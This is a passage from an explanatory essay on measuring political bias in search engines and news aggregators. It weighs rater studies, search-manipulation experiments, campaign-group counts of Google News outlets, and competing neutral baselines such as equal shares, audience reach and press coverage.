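The researchers then entered all 48 queries into Google and printed the top six results for each, without the query. Fifteen new raters sorted the six printouts on each topic from left to right. The positions they chose correlated at 0.60 with the ratings of the queries, so a right-leaning query tended to return a page that looked right-leaning to the raters.

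Some of this correlation may come from the words in the queries. Titles and snippets often repeat what the user typed, so the raters could probably see many of those words on the printouts. Hu and colleagues deleted them before scoring, but people can't ignore them as easily. Sorting also gives only an order, so six nearly neutral pages would get the same ranks, from 1 to 6, as six pages that ranged from far left to far right.

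Agreement seems much higher here than in the study of news articles. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability with a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for the queries and 0.94 for the results pages. But alpha describes the raters' average, and it rises with the number of raters. If there are k raters and the typical correlation between two of them is r, then

α = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

With 15 raters, an alpha of 0.94 implies an average correlation between raters (r) of about 0.5, so two people can rate the same page quite differently even when the average of all 15 ratings is reliable. Among the 16 people who rated the queries, r was lower, at about 0.3.

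Olsson, Madison and Ekström (2025), in *Is Google Liberal on Immigration?*, used raters to test a common conservative complaint. They collected the top 30 results for eight immigration-related terms, searched from eight municipalities. Five people rated each link for its attitude to immigration and for how political it was. The results were significantly positive about immigration overall, but the positive links tended to appear somewhat lower down. The top links were mostly neutral, according to the psychology news site PsyPost, so someone who reads only the first few would see less of this lean than someone who reads all 30.

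The lean varied considerably with the search term, while the municipalities got essentially the same links in slightly different orders. Most links were not political at all, which matters for the complaint because a positive attitude to immigration need not be partisan. For example, raters might see a page that tells newcomers how to find a language course as positive, even though it doesn't argue for open borders.

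### The raters' own politics

Raters' own views can affect their judgements. Gezici and colleagues tried to limit this by asking about stance instead of ideology and by combining several people's judgements, but they left the study of raters' biases to later research. Combining judgements removes individual quirks but not a bias that most raters share.

Such a bias is likely on Mechanical Turk. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson recruited 2,100 Americans there for a study published in 2015 and reprinted in Epstein's testimony to the US Senate (Epstein, 2023). Of these, 50% called themselves liberal and 20% conservative. Suppose 100 people in the same proportions rate a neutral article, with liberals and conservatives each seeing it as leaning 0.2 against their own side and the other 30 people seeing it as neutral. The average rating is then (50 × 0.2 - 20 × 0.2) / 100, or 0.06 towards conservatives.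 Recruiting a thousand more people in the same proportions would not change this average. Recruiting equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would bring it to zero, and reporting the two groups' ratings separately would show how far apart they are.

### Biased rankings and undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson tested whether a biased search ranking can change how people intend to vote, a shift they call the search engine manipulation effect. Three of their experiments each used 102 people from the San Diego area. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for Australian prime minister in 2010, and said who they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine with 30 real results about the election, six to a page. Afterwards they answered the same questions.

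All participants had access to the same 30 results, and only the order differed between groups. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. Another saw the reverse, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither candidate. In some experiments the researchers disguised the bias by moving one result that favoured the other candidate into third or fourth place.

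Their main measure is "vote manipulation power", or VMP. If x people in the two biased groups support the candidate their ranking favours before the search, and x′ do so afterwards, then

VMP = (x′ - x) / x

The published vote counts give these results for the Australian election:

| Experiment | Participants | Supporters of the favoured candidate, before and after | VMP | Gain as a share of the biased groups |
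|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 31, 46 | 48.4% | 22 points |
| San Diego, opposing result in fourth place | 102 | 30, 49 | 63.3% | 28 points |
| San Diego, opposing result in third place | 102 | 30, 41 | 36.7% | 16 points |
| US online, opposing result in third place | 2,100 | 701, 961 | 37.1% | 19 points |

In the online experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose from 50% to 69% among the 1,400 people in the biased groups. The VMP of 37.1% measures this rise relative to the initial support, not the share of people who changed their vote. The rise is still very large for a few minutes of searching.

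VMP also depends on how many supporters a candidate starts with. In a group of 100 people, a rise from 10 supporters to 20 gives a VMP of 100%, while a rise from 50 to 60 gives 20%, although the candidate gains ten supporters in each case. The study's most striking figure, a VMP of 80% among moderate Republicans, is hard to interpret without the starting number.

Few people in the online experiment noticed the bias. When the researchers asked whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, fewer than 9% of those in the biased groups mentioned it. This wording avoided suggesting bias to participants, but it probably missed some who noticed it and said nothing.

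The remaining experiment was the most realistic. Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election, before they had voted. They knew the candidates well, and the VMP was only 10.6%. With three candidates, if a third of each group had initially supported the favoured one, this would be a gain of about 3.5 percentage points. The study also reports a VMP of 19.8%, calculated after excluding 56 people who responded in the opposite direction to the one intended. Excluding people for that reason makes the effect look larger, so 10.6% is the better estimate.

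### Warnings and repeated searches

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the online experiment using the 2015 British election and tested whether warnings would help. They divided 3,600 participants, most of them American, equally among three conditions. Without a warning, the VMP was 39.0%. A banner stating that the rankings favoured a named candidate reduced it to 22.1%, and labels showing which candidate each result favoured reduced it to 13.8%. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower-ranked results, including those where the slant switched to the other candidate. Only alternating the two candidates' results prevented the effect entirely.

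Noticing the bias did not by itself protect people. Among those who saw no warning, the VMP was 67.9% for people who mentioned bias and 36.8% for the rest. Epstein and Robertson saw a similar pattern in 2015. They suggested that people may trust search rankings so much that they take bias toward a candidate as evidence of the candidate's merit. This explanation is speculative, because only 8% of participants mentioned bias and they were not randomly assigned to notice or mention it.

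*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) tested whether the effect grows with repetition. Its three experiments involved 1,488 undecided American voters, but only 528 of them used a search engine. The others saw biased posts on a mock version of Twitter or heard biased answers from a mock voice assistant.

The May 2016 search experiment concerned Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Some participants searched once, and others searched three times, with the same bias each time but partly new results. The VMP was 11.5% in the single-search group. In the repeated-search group, it was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three.

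These percentages depend on few people. Each condition had 176 participants in its biased groups, and the published percentages and test statistics fit net gains of 12, 17 and 19 supporters after the first, second and third searches. The growth from the first search to the third is therefore about seven people. The researchers also did not register their methods in advance, so they could have chosen an analysis after seeing the data.

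The effects on the other platforms were much larger. The VMP rose from 49.7% to 69.1% with repeated posts and from 72.1% to 98.6% with repeated spoken answers. But the experiment with posts used Australian candidates whom the participants barely knew, so its figures are weak evidence of how much a familiar candidate would gain.

### From the laboratory to an election

Familiarity with the candidates probably explains much of the difference between these experiments. One biased search produced a gain of 19 points when Americans chose between Gillard and Abbott, but only about 6 or 7 points when they chose between Trump and Clinton. In the Australian online experiment, the VMP was 38.7% for people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% for those who said they knew them well. So effects as large as those in the Australian experiments are more plausible in a local contest between unknown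 candidates than in a presidential race.

The rankings were also extreme. In the British experiment, the first 15 results all favoured one candidate, so a participant had to reach the third page to find one that favoured the other. The two rankings scored -2.86 and 2.83 on the researchers' scale from -5 to 5, calculated with the rank-weighted formula that Kulshrestha and colleagues had used for Twitter. Real results pages usually mix sources. An experiment that compared a 60–40 split with an even one would be more relevant to the leans that audits have reported, and would very likely find a smaller effect.

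Participants could not change the query on the mock search engine or consult another source, and they stated their preferences within minutes of reading the pages. A voter in a real campaign has weeks to forget an article or hear the other side. Epstein and colleagues argue that the experiments may still underestimate the effect, because real users could see similarly biased results hundreds of times. That is possible if the bias is consistent, but the same users would also encounter advertisements, news and friends with other views, and none of these experiments measured votes weeks later.

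### Tests by other researchers

Much of the evidence for large effects comes from Epstein's own group. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, the 13th study in the group's series on online influence, examines biased content across several platforms. The group has also applied the method to topics other than elections. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* includes an experiment that recruited 365 people to test whether biased results could shift their views about the origins of sexual orientation.

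Independent tests have had more mixed results. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered experiment on five debated topics. People with mild opinions saw search results that were balanced overall and differed only in how biased their order was. Attitudes changed no more with a biased order than with a balanced one. An exploratory analysis suggested that people instead moved towards the majority view among the results they examined.

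This is compatible with Epstein's findings if rankings influence people mainly by affecting what they read. Someone who stops after the first page of a strongly biased ranking has read almost nothing from the other side, but the order may matter little to people who look at results from both sides, since they read much the same material either way.

Search rankings may have less effect on people with firm opinions. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) tested people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. Some saw ten results ranked to favor the opposing view and others saw a balanced ranking, but the study found no evidence of systematic opinion change. Epstein's participants were undecided, so the two sets of results apply to different people.

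*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) can be compared with the experiment on repeated searches. Participants entered three queries on a debated topic and reported their attitude before the session and after each query. Most of the change came with the first query, which gives little support to the idea that each further search changes attitudes by a similar amount. Throughout this research, the search engine's influence is hard to isolate because, as Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024) point out, what people see, what they click and what they already believe all affect one another.

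### Changing only the snippets

These ranking experiments all changed which articles people could easily reach. No published experiment appears to have kept the links and their order the same and changed only how partisan the ordinary snippets were. The evidence that rankings influence voters therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of the amplified partisanship that Hu and colleagues found in snippets.

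Experiments on answer boxes come closest to testing snippets, because they change text on the results page. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, the vote manipulation power (VMP) was 44.1% with biased results alone and 48.7% when a similarly biased answer box appeared above them, a difference that was not significant. The researchers suspected that the biased results were masking the effect of the box, so they showed another 177 people neutral results with either a biased box or none. In that experiment, the biased box shifted votes. But an answer box gives a direct answer in the most prominent place on the page, and an ordinary snippet that uses "death tax" instead of "estate tax" is a much weaker signal.

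A direct test would be fairly simple because many pages contain both loaded and plain passages. A researcher could take one genuine snippet of each kind for each of ten links, then randomly show people either the loaded set or the plain set. Asking how partisan the results page looks would show whether readers notice the difference, and recording clicks would show whether it affects what they open. Detecting a change in votes would take far more people. If partisan snippets changed how two in every 100 people voted, and the researcher compared only the votes after the search, the study would need about 9,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

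## Counts by campaign groups and the choice of a neutral baseline

Some of the best-known claims about search bias come from campaign groups that sort the outlets in Google's results into left and right and compare the totals. One is the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative American organisation that L. Brent Bozell III founded in 1987 to document liberal bias in the media. According to Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*, Donald Trump shared an MRC report about Apple News in February 2026, and the report prompted the Federal Trade Commission to warn Apple's chief executive about possible suppression of content.

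Campaign groups' figures can change when others repeat them. The White House told readers that Apple News had promoted 620 stories from left-leaning organisations, but the MRC had counted 440 such stories out of 620, according to Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*.

### How the Media Research Center counts

After the midterm elections of November 2026, MRC researchers entered the names of 100 current and former members of Congress in Google's News tab. They sorted the outlets by the labels of the media-rating company AllSides. Ruiz (2026), in *247-to-29 Imbalance*, gives these totals:

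| Names searched | Stories from left-leaning outlets | Stories from right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Republicans | 120 | 23 |
| 50 Democrats | 127 | 6 |
| All 100 | 247 | 29 |

The MRC's president, David Bozell, took the totals as proof that Google favours one side. Searches for Democratic lawmakers returned slightly more left-leaning outlets than searches for Republicans, although according to the report's headline Google "floods" the Republican searches with leftist outlets. The parties differed more in right-leaning stories, which were almost four times as common for Republicans. Makhortykh and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Google's news box in 2024.

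The report's examples are not typical. Searches for House Speaker Mike Johnson and Representative Jim Jordan returned six and seven left-leaning stories, respectively, and no right-leaning ones. The average for the 50 Republicans was 2.4 left-leaning stories and about 0.5 right-leaning ones.

Using 100 names, half from each party, is a better choice of queries than many campaign groups make, but it still covers only one kind of search, and results vary by query. When AllSides audited Google News in the week before the 2022 midterms, left-leaning outlets supplied 96% of the results for "election" but 36% for "crime", according to The Daily Signal (2023). An auditor could get almost any figure in that range by choosing the search term.

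The MRC's monthly counts avoid the problem because they don't use a search query. At about 8:30 each morning, researchers record the top 20 stories on Google News and drop any from outlets without an AllSides label. The February figures come from *314-11* (2026) and the May figures from *Google News Pushes Election Doom as Trump Allies, UK Reform Score Wins* (2026), both published on NewsBusters, the MRC's own website.

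| Month in 2026 | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 314 (64%) | 162 (33%) | 11 (2%) |
| May | 393 (72%) | 141 (26%) | 10 (2%) |

A month of mornings is a reasonable sample of what Google News shows at that time of day. The daily repetition makes these figures much stronger than the count that the conservative blog PJ Media published in 2018, which gave liberal sites 96% of the results for "Trump". PolitiFact objected that a study of one moment would not produce the same results if repeated. In 2024, after Google dismissed one of the MRC's search studies as a one-off, MRC researchers ran two queries about the presidential candidates on four successive days, as NewsBusters' *Google Engulfs Search with 9x More Leftist News Outlets Over Four Days* (2024) describes. Four days in one campaign are only a slight improvement on a single day.

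AllSides got nearly the same result in its own audit. In *Google News Bias in 2026* (2026), 73% of 218 articles from two weeks in November 2025 came from outlets on the left, 25% from the centre and 1% from the right. Outlets with right-leaning labels are very likely rare on the Google News front page.

The MRC's judgements of tone deserve less confidence. In the May report, researchers rated 28 of 37 stories about Republican primaries and British elections as negative and one as positive. Twelve of the 37 concerned Britain, and all 12 raised the possibility that Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, might have to resign. His resignation would be bad for Labour and good for its right-wing challengers, so it is unclear which side these "negative" stories are supposed to hurt. An August report on opinion pieces relies on examples instead of a sample. Moon (2026), in *Google News Floods Daily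 Morning Feeds with Leftist, Anti-Trump Op-Eds*, argues that "Selected headlines tell the tale better than any deeper analysis could", but someone could also select headlines that support the opposite conclusion.

### What an AllSides label measures

AllSides rates outlets as left, lean left, centre, lean right or right. It combines the views of a panel of trained reviewers, two each from the left, centre and right, with surveys in which ordinary Americans rate content without knowing its source. This is fairer than letting a campaign group label its own opponents, and AllSides took no part in the MRC's Apple News study.

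Like an audience score, a label applies to everything an outlet publishes. One complaint in the February report is about a HuffPost article on flatulence, which would count as left-leaning because HuffPost does. Three of the ten stories counted as right-leaning in May were about sport. The MRC also lists the celebrity magazine People as left-leaning. A count of labels therefore measures which outlets Google shows, and only some of the stories counted are political.

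The labels also have a built-in reference point, because AllSides wants them to reflect the average judgement of Americans. If most large newsrooms are to the left of the average American, most large outlets will get a left-leaning label before Google ranks anything. A share of 73% would then combine the politics of the American press with any lean Google's ranking adds, and the count can't separate the two.

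Labels can change too. AllSides classed the business channel CNBC as centre in 2022, when CNBC supplied 5% of the articles on the Google News front page. By 2026 it was among the left-leaning outlets on the MRC's list. With the later label, left-leaning outlets' share of the articles in 2022 would have been 66% instead of the published 61%.

AllSides reports that the left's share of articles rose steadily, from 61% in 2022 to 63% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. It also warns that changes in its ratings affect comparisons between years, and the effect is large enough to alter this finding. In 2023, 15% of the articles came from outlets that AllSides had not rated, as its page *Google News* shows, but in 2025 almost none did. Among articles from rated outlets, the left's share in 2023 was 63 out of 85, or 74%, so it did not rise between 2023 and 2025. The right's share did fall, from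 7% to 1%, though 1% of 218 articles is only two or three.

### Google's reply and the group's answer

On 13 July 2026, the MRC published a report on Graham Platner, a Democrat who had just ended his campaign for the Senate in Maine. *Google Tries, Fails to Rebut MRC Special Report* (Pariseau, 2026) summarises the main finding, that neither Apple News nor Google News had a story about Platner's scandals in its top 20 on any morning between 1 November 2025 and 30 May 2026. The MRC had found at least 112 stories about Platner in conservative outlets. Bozell argued that both companies had buried the stories while Platner looked able to win.

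Google called the claims "totally false". In a statement that appears in *MRC Claims Apple News, Google News Buried Platner Coverage Before Campaign Collapse*, it objected that the MRC had checked once a day from a single account, although Google News updates all day and adapts to each user's interests and location.

Pariseau dismissed the reply as an evasion and a personal attack. MRC vice president Dan Schneider gave a fuller answer later in July, after Google repeated its objection to a similar report about Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan. Schneider told Straight Arrow News that nobody measures a patient's iron level continuously, so one check a day is valid. Schneider also said researchers had looked at other times of day and found no meaningful change.

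The comparison with a blood test works for the monthly shares, because a regular sample can estimate an average well, but it works badly for the claim that Google never showed a story. Suppose a story stays in the top 20 for three hours and could appear at any time of day. A single daily check has a one-in-eight chance of catching it. If ten such stories had appeared over the seven months, there is about a 26% chance that the checks would have missed all ten. Figures from the extra checks would be a better answer to Google than the analogy.

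Google's point about personalisation explains the overall lean less well. AllSides looked only at sections of Google News that don't vary by user, and found the same scarcity of right-leaning outlets. Personalisation could still matter for a single Senate race, since a reader in Maine might get more local news than the MRC's account did. The MRC could test this by recruiting people in different places to check what Google shows them. *More of the Same*, an audit of Google News and four other platforms, did this with 1,598 Americans of varied politics and locations.

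The Platner report also lacks a comparison. Right-leaning outlets rarely appear on Google News, and perhaps only 80 of their stories reached the morning top 20 in those seven months. If one in every hundred stories from such outlets concerned Platner, we would expect fewer than one of those 80 to be about him. Finding none is therefore unsurprising, even if Google's software treated him like every other candidate. The absence of critical stories from left-leaning outlets is harder to dismiss, but to show favouritism the MRC would have to compare it with the coverage Google News displayed of a Republican in similar trouble.

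### Candidates for a neutral baseline

People who agree that 72% of the stories on Google News come from left-leaning outlets and 2% from right-leaning ones can still disagree about what the shares ought to be, so better sampling would not end the argument. In its 2022 audit, AllSides called the question of whether Google should offer more balance "philosophical or ethical" and outside its analysis.

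The MRC usually expects equality between left and right, so it counts any large gap as bias. Gezici and colleagues applied the same standard to articles for and against a proposal, and Damião and colleagues first compared each of their five groups of parties with an even 20%. Using equal shares assumes that both sides deserve the same hearing, regardless of how much they publish, how many people read them and how accurate they are. That is attractive when two parties disagree about values but much less so for questions of fact, and in a country with many parties it gives a tiny party as much space as the government. In support of the MRC's case, Bozell quotes Google as telling publishers that it aims to "expose users to diverse perspectives". That aim supports giving conservative outlets more than 2%, but not necessarily half. The White House says that aggregators should feature all kinds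 of news "proportionately", but doesn't specify what the proportion should be based on.

A less political option is to compare search engines with one another. Damião and colleagues trace this approach to early work by Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, who defined bias as a departure from the average results of several engines. The auditor doesn't have to decide what a fair page looks like, but the method assumes that the engines' errors cancel out. If every engine leans the same way, none of them will look biased. In AllSides' *How Biased is Bing News?* (2026), 72% of articles came from the left, 22% from the centre and 5% from the right. Measured against the average of Google News and Bing News, Google is nearly neutral.

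Another possible baseline is the supply of articles. Kulshrestha and colleagues used supply as the baseline for Twitter, where they could collect every tweet that matched a query. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Google News results favor left-leaning media, report finds* (2018), John Gable, the chief executive of AllSides, used it informally when he explained Google's lean by saying that most online news, and most reading of it, comes "from a left perspective". A supply baseline treats whatever publishers produce as neutral, so one side can raise the share of results it is due by publishing more or by copying the same article to many sites.

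Using audience size as the baseline corrects for articles that nobody reads, and the MRC itself tried this in NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026). Its researchers took the trade magazine Press Gazette's list of the 50 most-visited news websites in the United States and removed aggregators and unrated sites. That left 25 sites on the left, eight in the centre and six on the right. The 50 sources that Apple News, Google News, MSN and Yahoo News promoted most in April included 23 of the 25 on the left, six of the eight in the centre, and only one of the six on the right, Fox News.

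This is the MRC's best evidence. The numbers are small, but if political leaning had nothing to do with promotion, a gap this large between left and right would arise less than once in a thousand times. The baseline depends on the assumption that people's reading habits are a fair guide to what they should see. It is also circular, as the report partly admits, because promotion by the news apps helps produce the visits. Finally, it counts each website equally, though weighting them by visits would show more accurately what Americans read.

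Google prefers a baseline of quality. It says its news algorithms assess relevance, authority and freshness, without regard to ideology. On this view, an unequal result is fair if the outlets differ in quality. The approach depends on measuring reliability without political bias.

An auditor can compare mentions of parties with a baseline drawn from past votes, current polls or press coverage, as Damião and colleagues did. Using past votes assumes that visibility should follow proven support, which favours established parties. Polls can include new parties, but they favour whoever is popular that week. Press coverage depends on editors' choices, so a search engine that exactly matched a biased press would look neutral.

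### One set of links, three verdicts

Suppose an audit collects 100 links, of which 60 go to left-leaning outlets, 25 to centrist outlets and 15 to right-leaning outlets. These links are compared with three baselines below. The second takes its shares from the MRC's list of most-visited sites, and the third averages the AllSides figures for Google News and Bing News. Those two AllSides audits covered front pages, so the third baseline is only an illustration for search results.

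| Baseline | Expected left | Expected centre | Expected right | Verdict on 60, 25 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for left and right | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 | Favours the left by 22.5 links |
| Most-visited news sites | 64 | 21 | 15 | Close to neutral |
| Average of two news services | 72.5 | 23.5 | 3 | Favours the right by 12 links |

Collecting a million links with the same shares would make all three verdicts more precise, but they would still differ by just as much. An auditor therefore has to choose the baseline before looking at the results, or report results for several baselines.

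Compared with each side's share of the most-visited sites, the actual counts from Google News are more skewed than the invented ones. In May 2026, the right's 2% was 13 points below its share of those sites, and the left's 72% was 8 points above. So the MRC's complaint does not depend on expecting equal shares for left and right, although Google News still looks ordinary compared with Bing News. A defender of Google would have to argue that quality explains the gap, and one study has tested that argument for search.

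### Predicting each outlet's share

In 2019, The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* compared the number of links each news site got from Google with the number its reach and reliability would predict. The magazine's journalists wrote a program that searched for 31 terms for each day of 2018, using a browser with no history, located in a politically centrist part of Kansas. The program collected 175,000 links from Google's news tab.

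A statistical model predicted each site's share of the links for each search term. The inputs were the site's popularity on social media, how often it covered the topic, its accuracy ratings from fact-checking websites, its Pulitzer prizes, and the results of a YouGov poll on Americans' trust in 37 news sources. If the model predicts 5% for a conservative site and Google gives it 3%, the site falls two percentage points short. A single shortfall doesn't prove bias, but if right-wing sites generally fell short and left-wing sites exceeded their predictions, Google would appear to favour the left.

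The Economist found no such pattern. The New York Times and other centre-left outlets got the most links, roughly as the model had predicted, and Fox News got more than predicted. Most far-right sites had poor trust scores and got few links, as did Daily Kos, a far-left site.

Two of the 31 search terms stood out. The New York Times had more links than predicted for "Trump", as PJ Media had complained, and Fox News had far more than predicted for "crime". The Economist concluded that Google mainly favours viral articles, because left-leaning outlets publish the most incendiary stories about Trump and right-leaning ones publish more gory crime coverage. That is a sensible guess, but with 31 terms, a couple of large prediction errors are likely by chance.

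Conservatives object that the reliability ratings may be partisan. Suppose two outlets are equally accurate and equally popular, but the fact-checkers dislike one outlet's conservative politics and mark it down. The model then predicts that the outlet will get 2% of the links instead of 5%. If the people who rate results for Google share the fact-checkers' dislike, Google's ranking may also give the outlet 2%. The prediction matches the result, so the model detects no bias. The Economist concedes that if fact-checkers and Pulitzer voters are partisan, "our model will be too".

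The trust scores came from a poll of the public as well as from journalists, and Google's results penalised an unreliable site on the left, Daily Kos, as well as those on the right. These facts partly answer the objection, but a single left-wing example doesn't show that the penalty is equally harsh on both sides. A national average of trust can also hide a deep split between Democrats and Republicans. Fitting the model twice, once with each party's trust ratings, would show how much the conclusion depends on whose ratings are used. If right-leaning sites matched the model's predictions in both versions, the objection would be much weaker.

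Google cited The Economist's result in 2023 when it rejected the AllSides audit of the 2022 midterms. By then the data were more than four years old, and they came from the news tab. They therefore can't settle a dispute about the Google News front page, where stories aren't chosen for their relevance to a search.

### Parties measured against votes, polls and the press

Damião and colleagues tested several baselines on the same set of party mentions, which their bots collected before the 2024 European election. They used the parties' seats in the outgoing European Parliament for past votes, and seat projections from a few days before the vote for polls. For press coverage, they gathered about 21,500 items that popular outlets had published in the previous two months. They searched the headlines and web addresses for party names, as they had with the search results, so the two counts are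 comparable.

The radical right's share of mentions on Google was 32 percentage points above its share of past seats, 30 points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of press coverage. The press gave the radical right more attention than its electoral strength suggested in every country except Poland. This extra coverage accounts for about 13 of the 30 points by which Google exceeded the polls. The other 17 points remain, and the other search engines showed the same pattern, so the excess appears even without assuming that all parties should get equal shares.

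ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than past votes or polls would predict, but no more than the press did. Whether it counts as biased therefore depends on whether the baseline for a chatbot should be the electorate or the news.

In the United States, Google's almost even split between the parties meets the equal-shares standard, but Republicans were significantly over-represented relative to state polls and the 2020 results. If 55% of a state's voters support the Democrats, for example, an even split gives Republicans five points more than their support. The gap was much larger for issues. On Google, those that matter more to Republican voters were over-represented by 47 points relative to their importance in voter surveys.

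The press baseline covers too long a period. The researchers compared searches from the week before the election with two months of news. Because search engines are supposed to favour fresh articles, a scandal or a surge of interest in early June would make a party look over-represented on Google even if the results matched that week's headlines exactly. Restricting the press sample to the days just before the searches would show how much of the remaining 17 points comes from timing.
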